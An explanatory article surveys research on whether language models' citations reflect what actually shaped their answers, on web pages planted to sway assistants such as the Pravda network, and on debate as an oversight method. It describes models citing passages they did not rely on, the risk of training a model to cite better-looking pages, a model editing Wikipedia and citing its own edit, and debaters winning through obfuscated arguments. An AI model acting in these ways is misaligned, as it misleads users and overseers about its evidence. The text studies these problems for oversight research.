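An honest-looking citation may not show where an answer came from. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the passages that models cited with those that most influenced their answers. They gave three models questions along with documents, audio clips or videos, and asked for a citation after each sentence. The models had no web search, so they only had to choose among the material they received.

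To measure a passage's influence, the researchers kept the model's answer fixed, replaced the passage with blank text of the same length, and recalculated how probable the model considered its answer:

drop = (average log-probability with everything visible) − (average log-probability with the passage hidden)

A drop of 0.35 means the probability of each word or word fragment fell, on average, to about 70% of its earlier value. A passage that the answer didn't depend on would give a drop near zero.

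OmniTrace finds influential passages without repeating this test for each one. As a language model writes each word, it assigns numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier parts of its input. OmniTrace adds up each passage's weights from the last third of the model's layers and selects the passages with the highest totals. Yan and colleagues then hid those passages and, separately, an equal number of passages the model had cited.

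With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the evidence OmniTrace selected had more effect than hiding the evidence the model cited, by a factor of 1.7 for documents and 3.1 for audio. For video, the effects were about equal. The model seems to add some citations without relying on the cited evidence. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

Results for other models differ. The document passages and video segments that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited had more influence on its answers than those OmniTrace selected, so citations are sometimes the better guide to what shaped an answer. All three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

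A cited passage can fully support a sentence without having influenced what the model wrote. Support is enough for a reader who wants to check the fact. The difference matters more to a developer who hopes that rewarding good citations will make a model rely on good sources, because the model might instead learn to write the same answer as before and cite a better-looking page.

### Pages written for assistants

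Publishers can write web pages for assistants to find when they search. Companies do this to promote products, much as they have long tried to raise their rank in search results, and political groups can do it to spread propaganda. Such a page can influence assistants' answers even if it has few human visitors and persuades none of them.

The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in the four assistants' responses about the Russia-Ukraine war, about three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Euronews reported in July 2026 that the problem was continuing (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

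Citations alone don't show that the network was targeting chatbots or that the tactic works well. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that 8% of chatbots' answers referred to such sites and only 5% repeated the disinformation. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets have published little on a subject. If so, adding reliable pages on neglected subjects would help as much as blocking bad ones. An assistant may also cite a propaganda page to refute it, and a count of citations doesn't distinguish this from an endorsement.

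A model that can change web pages might create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to submit web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its edit, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened on it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow links. Agents that can write to websites don't have that safeguard, so their developers need to stop them from citing pages they can edit.

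### Debate

To counter cherry-picking, Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, though they did not test this. The idea comes from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two models take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a model earns a reward only if a judge picks its side. In the supplement example, the opponent would win by citing the seven studies that found no benefit, so a model would gain little by leaving them out.

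To simulate a judge who knows less than the debaters, most debate experiments let the debaters read a long story but show the judge only their arguments and the passages they quote. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which an adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer, right or wrong. A WebGPT labeler who reads one answer and the references the model chose for it is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

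| Study | Debaters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | People, one round | No help to human judges |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People, several rounds | Judges 84% correct with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Language models | Human judges 88% correct, against 60% without help; model judges 76%, against 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Language models | Debate better than consultancy throughout; mixed results against a judge working alone |

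In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate helped most when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, it was often no better than letting the judge answer directly. Choosing web sources resembles the first case, since the model has read pages that the judge hasn't.

Those studies mostly used existing models or people. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael instead trained models to win debates (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in the same way. This is the most direct evidence that having an opponent changes what a model learns from trying to convince a judge, though the task was still reading comprehension.

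*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested claims closer to the disputes people look up online. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after reading arguments from AI advisers. Debate made their judgments roughly 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did. It also helped people who started out skeptical of mainstream science, but less.

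Debate has an advantage in the reading experiments that it lacks on the web, because the story contains the truth and software can confirm that a quotation comes from it. A website can be quoted exactly and still be wrong. If both debaters search the same poor collection of pages, both may miss the fact that would settle the question. An opponent would have helped with the Hindi question about merchant mariners only if it had searched in Hindi.

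Winning a debate may also depend on skill rather than truth. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which methods that made conversational AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Those models had no opponent, so the result applies more directly to consultancy than to debate. But a debater can still make an argument so long that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people. Theorists have since proposed rules that would prevent it under certain assumptions, but nobody has shown that those assumptions hold for arguments about web evidence.

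Giving each side a debater can make a settled question look open. For example, someone who insists the sky is aqua would get equal time and a skilled advocate. Judges can allow for this if the debaters must report how much evidence each side has, as well as their best examples. Debate also takes more of the judges' time.

A variant that needs fewer resources would keep the ordinary answer and add one critic with its own search tool. The critic would earn a reward only for finding a reliable page that changed the judge's verdict, and the answering model would then lose reward. If the critic searched thoroughly and found nothing, the judge would have some reason to think that the cited passages were representative. In the supplement example, the critic would only need to find the other seven studies.
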